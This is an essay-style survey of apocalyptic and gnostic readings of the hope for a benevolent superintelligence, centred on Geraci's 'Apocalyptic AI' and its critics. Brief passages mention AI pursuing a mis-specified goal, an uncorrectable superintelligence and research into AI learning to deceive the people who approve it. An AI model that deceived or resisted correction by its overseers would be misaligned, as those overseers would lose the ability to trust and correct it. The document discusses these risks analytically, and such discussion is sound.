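# Apocalyptic and gnostic readings of the hope for a benevolent superintelligence

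## The hope for a benevolent superintelligence and the religious terms applied to it

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Some people expect that such a machine could end disease, poverty and perhaps death if its makers give it the right goals. This expectation is decades old. It was once found mainly in science fiction, on mailing lists and in a few popular books by computer scientists, but some of the people who run large AI companies now share it.

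Scholars of religion, political theorists and theologians see in the hope for a benevolent superintelligence an old religious story about the end of the present age, with a machine in the place of God. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, named one version of this hope "Apocalyptic AI". Other critics borrow from Eric Voegelin, a twentieth-century political philosopher, and call it gnostic, by which they mean roughly a belief that people with the right knowledge can remake a badly made world and save themselves. Judging either reading requires knowing what the people who hold this hope wrote, because their accounts differ.

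### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Most versions of the hope for a benevolent superintelligence rely on an argument from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

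1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than humans do. Humans managed to design this one, so it should be able to design something better than itself.
4. The better machine is a better designer still, and the step repeats. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".
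5. Human intelligence falls far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make.

Good's definition more or less guarantees one improved machine, but not that later improvements will be large enough to be useful. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better, and the gain keeps halving. The improvements never stop, but the total gain levels off at about 21 percent. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, and whether they do is an engineering question that cannot be settled by definition.

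Good also made the conclusion conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Gizmodo has noted that people who quote the passage usually omit this condition, along with the opening sentence about survival. Much of the later debate is already present in these two claims, that humanity needs the machine and that the machine has to stay controllable.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth). Nobody did, which counts against his sense of timing but leaves his argument largely unaffected, since none of its steps includes a date.

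### Singularity, alignment and mind uploading

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil traces the word's history in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. Mathematicians use the word for a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero, and astrophysicists use it for the centre of a black hole. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, spoke in the 1950s of an approaching singularity in human history, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the idea in the 1980s.

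The term "singularity" is used for two mechanisms. Good described a loop in which machines design machines. Kurzweil accepts the loop but puts more emphasis on accelerating technical progress. He argues that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He says this growth would remain finite and continuous, and would look like a rupture only to humans who had not enhanced themselves.

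Neither mechanism makes the machine kind. Good's loop would improve a machine's ability to reach its goals, whatever they were. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. Muehlhauser and Helm, who took the intelligence explosion seriously, described an early form of this idea, in which we give the AI a goal system that matches what we want before it improves itself beyond our control.

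Making a superintelligence benevolent is harder than it sounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), gave a much-repeated illustration in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagined programmers who train an AI to make humans smile. The AI grows powerful and covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces, which meets the goal it learned in training but kills everyone. A benevolent superintelligence, then, is one whose makers have given it the right goal. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, also by Yudkowsky, treats benevolence as something engineers have to design into a mind rather than something to expect from clever machines.

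Mind uploading, a separate idea, means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it goes on living there. Someone would have to record a brain in enough detail to capture whatever makes that person think and remember as they do, then write and run a program that behaves the same way. Even if all of that works, some philosophical doubt remains about whether the person survives, because the program might be a new person with the same memories while the original person dies.

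### Five statements of the hope

In Kurzweil's account, the reward is personal. "Our mortality will be in our own hands," he writes, adding that living as long as we want is subtly different from living forever. He predicts that robots the size of blood cells will reverse ageing, that machine intelligence will grow inside human brains until it outweighs the biological part, and that intelligence will eventually spread through the universe. Almost the only condition is that the trend continues. Kurzweil does call the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian", and warns that it will amplify people's power to act on their destructive inclinations. But he says little about alignment in the opening chapter, because he expects the future machines to be human, only without the biology. The chapter's epigraph quotes Good's argument but omits the proviso about control that immediately follows.

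*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), written when Yudkowsky was twenty, is far more passionate. The word "singularitarian" now commonly means someone who expects a singularity and thinks people should work to make it go well. Yudkowsky's definition required a person to want greater-than-human intelligence and to work for it. A section headed "Apotheosis", which means raising a human to the rank of a god, describes the hoped-for outcome as "the true Utopia", with endless growth for every human being. Yudkowsky counted 150,000 deaths a day and wanted to end them. He wrote that the outcome was "not a promise", because superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up into spare atoms. He still wanted to hurry because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) would otherwise come first.

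By 2004 the race was against a different danger, other people's carelessly built AI. Yudkowsky now proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished we were. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this would not help Fred by giving him box A. The AI would do something similar for all of humanity, acting where people's better-informed wishes agree and holding back where they diverge. Yudkowsky promised rather little about the resulting world. The scheme was a first step for finding out what people would want, and if they turned out not to want the scheme, the AI should replace itself or shut down. It still required someone to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrote its own code, and he acknowledged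 that the technical challenge might be too hard.

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) bases his hope for a benevolent superintelligence on cases in which competition makes everyone worse off. Fish farmers who share a lake would all do better if everyone filtered their waste, but each saves money by switching the filter off, so they ruin the lake. Arms races work the same way. Alexander names the force behind such traps Moloch, after the ancient god of child sacrifice, and fears that it will eventually destroy everything people value. An authoritarian state might suppress the competition at home but would probably lose to rivals abroad. He therefore hopes for a "Gardener", something powerful enough to end the competition and devoted to human values. He calls this aim to "kill God", meaning blind forces like Moloch. The Gardener's devotion to human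 values is essential, since one with other values would be just as hard to remove.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the most down-to-earth version of the five in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. They might make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five or ten, and in that time eliminate most cancer, prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease and double the human lifespan to about 150. He does not expect faster progress, because cells grow at their own pace, trials take time, and intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He is less confident about poverty, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace and democracy unless people fight for that. The essay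 describes what happens if "everything goes right", and does not claim that it will.

### Apocalypse, eschaton and millennium

Some of these writers use religious words themselves. Yudkowsky wrote of apotheosis and Alexander of killing God, and Good remarked that Man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", which combines a device of Greek theatre with a verse of Genesis. But jokes and section titles are weak evidence for a critic's argument. The scholars' terms describe the structure of a story, usually modelled on the Book of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament.

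An apocalypse was originally a text that revealed hidden things about the end of the present age. The Greek word means an unveiling. In Revelation, a writer who gives his name as John tells Christian communities in what is now western Turkey what he has seen. Plagues and wars strike the earth, and the power that persecutes the faithful falls. An angel binds Satan for a thousand years, during which the martyrs reign with Christ. Satan then returns for a last battle and loses, and God judges the dead. Then John sees a new heaven and a new earth, and the New Jerusalem, a city where nobody dies or grieves any more, coming down from God.

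The everyday sense of "apocalypse", which covers only the catastrophe, is misleading here. John wrote the Book of Revelation to console his readers, and the plagues in it lead to a good outcome. A scholar can therefore call a cheerful forecast like Kurzweil's apocalyptic without misusing the word.

The eschaton (Greek for "the last thing") is the final state of the world and of humanity in a religious account of history. In Revelation it is the New Jerusalem, a city that God sends down and that humans have no part in building. The eschaton is therefore transcendent, meaning that it comes from beyond the ordinary world and its history. Things within the world and its history, such as a vaccine or a peace treaty, are immanent. Voegelin criticized people who try to move the eschaton from the beyond into history.

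Millenarianism, named after Christ's thousand-year reign, is the expectation of a coming age of peace and plenty on earth, and it need not be Christian. Christians have long disagreed about the order of events. Some hold that Christ returns first and begins this age, while others hold that believers help bring it about and Christ returns at its end. The second view gives people far more to do, so it is closer to hopes that rest on engineering.

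The religious terms fit some of the five texts better than others. Amodei's healthier and richer world resembles a millennium, though it arrives through laboratory work and history continues afterwards. In 2000, Yudkowsky wrote about life "without end", which is much closer to an eschaton, but in 2004 he hardly described a final state.

### Uploading, aligned AI and safety research

People on both sides tend to argue about two hopes and a line of work all at once, but a person can take up any one of them without the others.

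The hope for immortality by uploading concerns what becomes of a person, and it depends on whether a scan can capture a mind and whether the copy is still that person. Its best-known early advocate is Hans Moravec, the roboticist who wrote *Mind Children* (1988). A superintelligence might speed up the work, but uploading does not strictly require one, and someone could hope for it without having thought about an AI's goals.

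The hope for an aligned superintelligence is about what a machine would do for everybody, and it could be fulfilled even if a copy of a person's mind would not be that person. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but he does not expect it within the five to ten years he is writing about, and his forecast does not depend on it. The forecast would fail if alignment failed, or if laboratories and governments stayed slow however intelligent the AI became.

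Amodei suggests that once people live to 150, medicine may improve fast enough that most of those alive today could live as long as they want, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it. An objection to the wish to escape death therefore applies to his hope as well as to the hope for uploading. An objection to contempt for the body applies mainly to uploading, since Amodei wants bodies to work better.

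AI safety research is technical and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI, whatever the researchers hope or fear about the far future. For example, some researchers check whether an AI that learned to earn people's approval has also learned to deceive them. They need only think that AI could do serious damage and that work now can make the damage less likely, which doesn't require believing in any coming age.

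Some of the people who hope for a benevolent superintelligence also work on its dangers. Yudkowsky wrote the *Principles* and then worked on the technical problem of building a safe AI. Amodei says that he concentrates on risks because they are all that stands between humanity and a good future. He followed his hopeful essay with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which turns to the dangers, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. But a researcher's result can be correct whatever the motive behind it. If a critic showed that Moravec's uploaded minds closely resemble the resurrected bodies of Christian belief, that would not change how likely an AI trained on smiles is to fill the solar system with them.

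## Robert Geraci's account of Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci drew the comparison between Moravec's uploaded minds and the resurrected bodies of Christian belief. As a graduate student in religious studies, he planned a dissertation on religion, science and art, and chose robotics as the science because he thought robots were cool. He found that the roboticists were writing about immortality and the raising of the dead. In *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells*, an episode of the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, he recalls that their books were "the most religious things I had read".

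Robert Geraci uses "Apocalyptic AI" to mean the belief that intelligent machines will bring a new world, and that people will enter it and live forever by uploading their minds. His journal article *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) compared popular science books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses. His 2010 book with the same main title added interviews and fieldwork. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), a paper in *Zygon*, traces the spread of these ideas to magazines, government reports and a new university.

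Geraci takes most of his material from Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot* (1999) and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near*. Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, came first, with a 1978 article in the magazine Analog. Geraci thinks Moravec gets too little credit. In *unending publicity*, a 2011 post on his blog, he complained that a ten-page magazine article on the singularity named Kurzweil a dozen times but never mentioned Moravec.

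In the first stage of Moravec's future, robots do the work, mostly in space, and people live comfortably on their shares in the robot companies. In the second, people upload their minds, and machine intelligence spreads through the universe, turning matter into something that thinks. The order resembles that of Revelation, where a thousand good years on earth come before the new heaven and the new earth.

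### The four elements

In his 2008 article, Geraci lists three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a new, heavenly world, and the transformation of human beings to live there in purified bodies. All three rest on a dualism that divides everything into good and bad. When Geraci writes for general readers, as in AI and Faith's *Exploring Technology, Faith, and the Future*, he lists this dualism as the first of four features.

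Geraci finds dualism in both ancient apocalyptic writing and Apocalyptic AI. 4 Ezra is a Jewish text from about 100 AD, a generation after a Roman army destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem. Its narrator asks an angel why God lets the empire prosper while God's own people suffer. The angel replies that God made two worlds, a present one full of toil and a better one to come. In Geraci's reading, Moravec and Kurzweil divide the person instead, valuing the mind and seeing the body as holding it back. Moravec thinks that life made of protein will never think as well as machines will.

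These dualisms differ in that the two worlds of 4 Ezra follow one another in time, while a mind and its body exist together from the start. Still, in both accounts the good side is at a disadvantage now but will eventually win.

**Alienation.** 2 Baruch, another Jewish text of the same period, opens with the fall of Jerusalem. Baruch says that those who were never born are lucky, and he tells the farmers to stop sowing because a harvest is now pointless. Moravec complains about biology, because we learn slowly, forget quickly and then die. He calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death.

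This is probably the weakest of the four parallels. Baruch mourns a conquered city and wants to know whether God is just. Geraci himself describes the ancient hope as a hope that God will defeat the forces that make good people suffer. Moravec's story has no oppressor and no victims waiting for a verdict, so it has no place for the last judgment, which is central to Revelation. Many people also resent death without expecting a new world, so resentment of death can't be what makes a view apocalyptic.

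**A perfect new world.** The parallel is much closer here, because the New Jerusalem of Revelation and the machine world both replace the old order. Moravec writes that robots spreading across space will leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Kurzweil expects the universe's "dumb" matter to become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Both describe physical reality giving way to something more like mind, rather than an improved version of the present world. Geraci identifies cyberspace as the place where the uploaded will live.

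**Purified bodies.** In 1 Corinthians 15, Paul writes that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, that the dead will rise imperishable, and that those still alive will be changed. Moravec and Kurzweil similarly argue that a biological brain cannot keep up in a world of far better machines, so a person who wants to live there has to move into other hardware. At first that means a robot body, but later even this is optional. Kurzweil says that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine".

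Moravec also suggests that future minds with enough computing power could simulate dead people so accurately that the copies would be as good as the originals. In an interview quoted by Elon University, he said that the robots "are much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children".

Moravec and Kurzweil argue that a copy of the pattern of activity in someone's brain is still the same person, because a person is that pattern. 2 Baruch addresses a related worry about identity. The earth returns the dead looking just as they did, so that the living can recognise them, and the righteous take on the splendour of angels only afterwards. Moravec has only his theory to support the claim that the right person comes back, whereas Baruch can rely on God to ensure it.

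Not every writer in the group fits all four elements. Geraci notes that Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies, and that the AI author David Levy never quite says whether people will upload their minds. Still, in the book Geraci calls the promises of Apocalyptic AI almost identical to those of the Jewish and Christian traditions. That seems too strong. The last two elements match well and the first matches in outline, but the second matches only if a short memory counts as the same kind of trouble as a ruined city.

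### Evolution in the place of God

In ancient apocalypses, the good ending is certain because God has already decided it. Almost all advocates of Apocalyptic AI reject this God, and according to Geraci, they base their certainty on evolution instead.

The argument begins with evolution, which produced brains. Brains then produced technology, which now improves far faster than brains do. Moravec relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles roughly every two years. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one case of accelerating progress, which he calls the "law of accelerating returns". In this view, machines must overtake people fairly soon, and by then science will also understand the brain well enough to copy a mind out of it. Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher in Geraci's group, suggests that the rise of supremely intelligent machines may be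 built into the laws of physics.

Evolution as biologists understand it could not guarantee a benevolent superintelligence, because it has no goal and most of the species it has produced are extinct. Moore's law describes how one industry performed over some decades, which is decent evidence about the next few years but much weaker evidence about the fate of the universe. Even a reliable trend in computing power would not show that the machines will be kind.

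In *Robot*, Moravec assumes that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values", so we can regard them as "children of our minds". He also expects antisocial software to sell badly and go out of production. Yudkowsky's worry about machines with the wrong goals has no real equivalent in Moravec. This part of Geraci's account fits Moravec and Kurzweil much better than it fits people who fear that superintelligence will go wrong by default.

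Geraci objects on practical grounds to treating the trend as inevitable, though he does not say it will fail. If evolution will lead to paradise whatever anyone does, people have little reason to argue about which robots to build. On his blog he wrote that he refuses to believe our technological choices are predetermined.

### What the evidence shows

Most of Geraci's evidence is close reading, which is the right method for a claim about what certain books contain. Some of the writers he studies use religious language openly. Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and writes of the need for a new religion. Moravec, who was not a Christian, filled *Robot* with biblical allusions. Geraci told Hunger for Wholeness that he thinks both men did this knowingly.

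Geraci also makes a causal claim, that these beliefs are "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". He reasons that Moravec and Kurzweil wrote in the United States, where Christian ideas permeate public life even for people who reject them. This is plausible, and the allusions in *Robot* show that Moravec at least had the Bible in mind, but it doesn't prove the claim. Someone who dreads dying and spends all day with computers might think of copying a mind without any Christian influence. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload from a study of ancient Christianity, though he thinks one can see in hindsight how the wish arose from it.

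Geraci also spent a summer at Carnegie Mellon studying how far the ideas had spread among people who build robots. Many of the older faculty knew Moravec and had read *Mind Children*, and quite a few graduate students had met the ideas in science fiction. Yet many people there told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before he asked. Moravec had retired from the university and declined to meet, saying by email that he was too busy making it happen.

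Geraci's only statistic comes from a survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent of whom had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, most often by Moravec or Kurzweil. He recruited respondents through robots.net, a website for hobbyists, "and elsewhere". The Zygon paper gives neither the number of respondents nor the response rate. Respondents chose to take part, and people who enjoy speculative books may have been more likely to do so, so the figure can't be generalized to all roboticists. It also counts everyone who had read such a book, presumably including some who disagreed with it strongly.

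The same problem affects much of his evidence from the press. In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, with a circulation of more than 385,000, published a special report on the singularity. Most of the contributors thought it very distant or impossible, and only two essays argued for it. Geraci takes the report as proof of the movement's growing significance, since the editors thought the subject worth debating. He also counts novels in which uploading goes badly, because they make the idea familiar. Evidence that includes praise, criticism and satire can show that the movement's ideas are becoming better known, which matters for his argument that these books shape public discussion, but it is poor evidence that more people believe them.

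The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, and the US Department of Commerce sponsored conferences on merging nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to enhance people. Two foundation officials, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, edited the proceedings and argued that enhancing human performance should be a national priority. Bainbridge, at least, openly believed in uploading, and he helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make it possible.

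Kurzweil then spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in December 2003. In 2007, a report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee discussed the singularity. Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. He shows that legislators had heard the ideas and that the act reflected worries about cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines. It's less clear that the ideas caused the increase in spending, because legislators could have supported nanotechnology for other reasons, such as better batteries.

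Singularity University was Geraci's most dramatic example. Kurzweil and his partners opened it at a NASA research park in California with funding from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. The curriculum included energy, medicine, law and finance, so some applicants may have wanted business contacts more than eternal life. Geraci had doubts too, writing on his blog in August 2011 that he hoped the university would do more than create "entrepreneurial opportunities" and pay Kurzweil.

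### The comparison with Japan

If the hope for uploading comes from the religious background of the West, engineers with a different background should tell different stories about robots. Geraci looked for such a case in Japan.

Shinto, Japan's indigenous tradition, recognises *kami*, a sacred power that can dwell in rocks, trees, people and the things people make. A robot can therefore have a spirit without proof that it thinks. Minoru Asada, a robotics professor at Osaka University, credits this animism for the Japanese readiness to treat a machine as "a friend or partner". When factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and some visitors prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have "the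 Buddha-nature within them".

In these examples, the robot joins the world as it is, without people needing to be rescued from their bodies or history having to end. Geraci concludes that religious practices directly affect how a culture makes and receives technology, and that there are alternatives to the Western story.

The second conclusion is sound, since one alternative is enough to establish it. The first needs evidence from more than two countries, because these two also differ in their industries, labour markets and comic books. Geraci points out that few Japanese would call themselves Shintoist. He also says that Mori's remark means less than journalists suppose, because in Mori's Buddhism everything has the Buddha-nature, and Mori doubts that we can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Geraci adds that the subject needs considerably more data.

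More recently, Geraci has sounded warier of neat contrasts between civilisations. In an interview with Hunger for Wholeness, he cited the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan, who countered the claim that Christianity caused the environmental crisis by noting that Buddhist monks in China cleared forests despite their professed values. Similarly, a tradition's teachings about objects are an unreliable guide to what its engineers will do with robots.

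### Why Geraci calls it religion

The groups that promote uploading mostly describe themselves as philosophical or scientific. Geraci still calls them religious, following David Chidester, a historian of religions who defines religion as the way people negotiate what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition doesn't require a god. Transhumanists, who want to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds through technology, qualify because they work out what humans are by comparison with the superhuman beings they hope to become.

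Geraci also borrows Chidester's phrase "authentic fake", which means something fraudulent that still serves real religious functions. It may give people a sense of transcendence, a purpose and a community, even though its claims to be a religion are dubious. Geraci calls the uploading branch of transhumanism a clear example.

The definition is very broad. Somebody who campaigns for the rights of apes, or who argues that no machine could ever love, is also negotiating the boundaries of the human. Readers who think of religion as worship or revelation will feel that Geraci has won the argument only through his choice of definition. He half admits this danger in AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, comparing the scholar of religion to a worker with a hammer, for whom everything looks like a nail. Under a stricter definition, he could still claim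 that these writers promise immortality and the return of the dead, as religions do, and that the promise gives some readers a purpose.

"Fake" is awkward for a different reason. Geraci praises the "intellectual honesty" with which the authors present their spiritual claims, and he declines to judge whether uploading will work. If it does work, it is hard to see what was fraudulent. The phrase makes more sense as a comment on what counts as a religion than as a judgment of the engineering, but a casual reader will probably take it as a judgment of the engineering.

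Geraci does not mean "religion" as an insult. He wrote on his blog that religion is a tool and, like other tools, not inherently evil. He added that Julian Huxley, the biologist who named transhumanism, also considered it religious.

### Truth, research and politics

Geraci's account does not imply that the predictions are false. In *The Cult of Kurzweil*, a 2011 essay for the magazine Religion Dispatches, he called it "totally unclear" whether Moravec and Kurzweil were right, and said this probably mattered less than their growing following. He has since told Hunger for Wholeness that he is "on the fence" about superintelligence. He does not try to answer whether a forecast's likeness to religion should lower anyone's confidence in it.

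Geraci writes in his Zygon paper that Western robotics research "does not and cannot depend upon" the promises of Apocalyptic AI, and someone building a firefighting robot can ignore them. Geraci's argument is about the public story of what robots are for, which affects who gets funding and what people expect.

In *Martial bliss*, a paper on how popular robotics books treat war, Geraci (2011) argues that a just future requires moving beyond apocalyptic talk and putting human welfare ahead of the welfare of robots. He also finds Moravec's economics harder to believe than his superintelligence. He says that someone who owned robots that could do all the world's work would be unlikely to hand out the shares.

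### Ali's objection about race and colonialism

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, makes the most far-reaching criticism of Geraci's account. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019), he argues that religion and race developed together in the modern West, so scholars who study one without the other will mistake a particular history for a universal one. Ali asks whom Geraci includes in "our" when he writes of "our traditionally religious concerns".

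Geraci observed that advocates of Apocalyptic AI treat the human body as irrelevant and long for a body purified of its humanness. Ali objects that human bodies have skin, a principal marker of race. He argues that European thought long associated white people with reason and everyone else with the body, so ranking mind above body repeats an old ranking of peoples, whether or not the writer intends it. He adds that the people who hold these hopes are overwhelmingly white, male and Western.

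Geraci mentions technology's part in the war against the Antichrist, the enemy in Christian apocalypses, but he never says who the Antichrist was supposed to be. Medieval Christians often identified him with Muslims. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk whose prophecies deeply influenced later ideas of history, identified the Antichrist with the Muslim ruler Saladin. Columbus, whose views descended from Joachim's, wanted to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule.

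Ali's largest claim is that Apocalyptic AI, along with talk of AI as a threat to human survival, works as a strategy, possibly only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance when others contest it. He calls the anxiety behind it "White Crisis" and links its present form to Donald Trump's election and Brexit.

The charge of omission is fair. Ali found only two references to race in the works of Geraci that he consulted. In his own book, Geraci says that a study of this kind should attend to ethnicity, gender and class, then says that he will not deal with most of them. The claim about strategy has much less support. That a group is mostly white does not show what its ideas are for, and many engineering departments with no interest in uploading would also be mostly white. The dates don't support the claim either, since Moravec published on uploading in 1978 and Kurzweil's main books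 were out by 2005. Ali allows for some of this by speaking of contribution rather than causation, and by saying that a crisis of whiteness gives the project urgency. That weaker claim might be true, but he would need to show that people who feel the crisis are drawn to the project, and the article has no evidence of this.

Geraci welcomed the criticism, and some of his later work moves closer to it. In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) argues that humanity would have to overcome its habits of imperial domination before it could welcome a machine with general intelligence. He thus treats empire as a serious problem, but his argument does not settle whether the hope for uploading is itself a product of empire.

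Geraci's interest in India had begun earlier and for other reasons. In 2010 he had written that nobody knew how India's religious traditions might affect robotics, and he later went to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore to find out. He told AI and Faith that scientists there often began by saying that religion and science had little to do with each other in India, then described the rituals in their laboratories. One is Ayudha Puja, a Hindu festival at which people honour their tools, which in a laboratory can include scientific instruments.

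This work led to two books, *Temples of Modernity* (2018) and *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which compares India with the United States. Geraci concluded that Silicon Valley should not supply all the values that guide AI. He does not expect better values to win easily, because a technology company can offer someone who holds them $400,000 a year to forget about them. He does not want to abandon stories of technological salvation altogether, and in *Futureproofing Humanity* (2026) he asks for "a responsible myth" committed to a shared human civilisation and possibly a posthuman one.

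## How scholars extended the apocalyptic reading from uploading to aligned AI

Geraci built his account on books that promise people immortality inside machines. Many who now hope for a benevolent superintelligence don't expect that kind of immortality. They want a machine that is powerful and good, and would be content to keep their bodies. Later scholars have also applied the apocalyptic reading to this newer hope, often without saying which parts of the reading still hold.

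Geraci still treats the body as central. In the Broadband Breakfast interview *AI Apocalypse?*, he says that to live in the new world God promises, "you have to have a glorious new body". He adds that the language has changed little since he began studying it, but that "what was once very weird is kind of everywhere".

### The four elements in the hope for aligned AI

The perfect new world is the element of the apocalyptic reading that carries over most easily from uploading to aligned AI. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, describes a belief that technology will produce the perfected world that Christians expect from the Kingdom of Jesus. That belief doesn't require uploading. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of AI executives' writing, finds a similar promise in a text that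 presents AI as the culmination of technological progress and forecasts prosperity for everyone. How well the element fits depends on how much the writer promises. The CDAMM entry also mentions moderate forecasts, in which life improves but still ends, and Amodei's essay is closer to those than to Revelation.

Discontent with the present world is also part of the hope for aligned AI, which may match the ancient texts better in this respect than the hope for uploading did. Unlike Moravec's story, Alexander's has an oppressor, Moloch, which the Gardener must defeat much as God defeats the persecuting power in Revelation.

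But Moloch has no intentions, and the fish farmers in Alexander's example can ruin their lake without being wicked. In her CDAMM entry, Susannah Crockford notes that Apocalyptic AI treats the present order as ignorant and inadequate, while Jewish and Christian apocalypses treat it as morally evil. In most hopes for aligned AI, too, the present order is ignorant and inadequate rather than evil.

The parallel with the purified body weakens most. Amodei wants healthier and longer-lived human bodies, which are far from the imperishable ones in Paul's letter. A definition broad enough to cover any great improvement in health would also include antibiotics.

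Dualism takes a different form in the hope for aligned AI. Moravec and Kurzweil rank the mind above the body, but a person who hopes for aligned AI need not. The sharp division is instead between a future in which the machine shares human values and one in which it does not. Yudkowsky and Alexander both expect few outcomes in between, because they think a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be too strong to correct. This division only loosely parallels the two worlds of 4 Ezra, which follow one another, whereas the two futures of aligned AI are alternatives. It also depends on a claim about the machine's power, which someone could refute by showing that people could correct a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

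An aligned superintelligence also fits the role of God better than anything in Geraci's account of uploading, where evolution guarantees the ending and uploaded people become the higher beings themselves. It would be a separate mind, far above people, that looks after them. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2020) discusses a comparison by Randall Reed, who finds that three traditional attributes of God map easily onto a superintelligence, which would be all-powerful, all-knowing and present everywhere.

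The remaining attribute, perfect goodness, does not follow from the other three. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, argues that any level of intelligence can occur with any degree of goodness. For people who hope for aligned AI, making a superintelligence good is an unsolved engineering problem, whereas believers in a good God already take God's goodness as given.

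Some people who hoped for a benevolent superintelligence anticipated the religious comparison and disliked it. They discussed a superintelligence called the Sysop, short for "system operator", an idea from Yudkowsky's early writings. In a 2002 set of questions and answers about the Sysop, Mitchell Howe wrote that comparing it to God required "a pretty unusual concept of God", since it would want no worship, would take orders from mortals and might never exist. Howe has a point about obedience, because the God of Revelation does not take orders from people. The comparison works better for what the machine could do than for how people would relate to it.

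### A choice between salvation and ruin

In an ancient apocalypse, God is certain to win, and whether readers stay faithful decides only how they are judged. In the hope for aligned AI, the ending itself depends on whether engineers get the AI's goals right.

Crockford compares the optimistic view of technology to postmillennialism, the Christian view in which believers help to build the good age. The comparison fits the role of human labour but leaves out the danger that a mistake in building AI could destroy the world. Postmillennialists don't expect their own mistakes to do this, though slow work may delay the kingdom.

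A post on the blog New Savanna (2026) argues that AI forecasts differ from earlier apocalyptic predictions because some of the people who forecast a transformation by AI are also building the AI. The Millerites, an American movement that expected Christ's return in the 1840s, could only wait for it. The blog is not a scholarly source, but the argument doesn't depend on scholarly authority. In practice, the difference means that governments can ask a laboratory to delay a model.

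The pairing of hope and danger also helps explain why scholars see the same pattern in people who disagree with each other. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, describes a utopian fantasy that comes with an apocalyptic threat. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* observes that advocates of safety and advocates of acceleration both believe in a coming threshold, although safety advocates want to prevent the loss of everything human beyond it. That is a large difference to set aside, because people who expect the same event can still disagree about what to do.

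Some people who promise a good future with AI treat it as inevitable rather than as a choice. In the executive's text that *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* examines, progress compounds until it produces AI, and "we" passively receive the benefits. This view is close to Moravec's and Kurzweil's reliance on evolution. *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* lists fatalism among the biases that secular talk of utopia and catastrophe may share with older millennial movements. The charge of fatalism fits the executive's text better than it fits Yudkowsky, who spent years trying to change the outcome.

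### Singler's fieldwork on hope and despair

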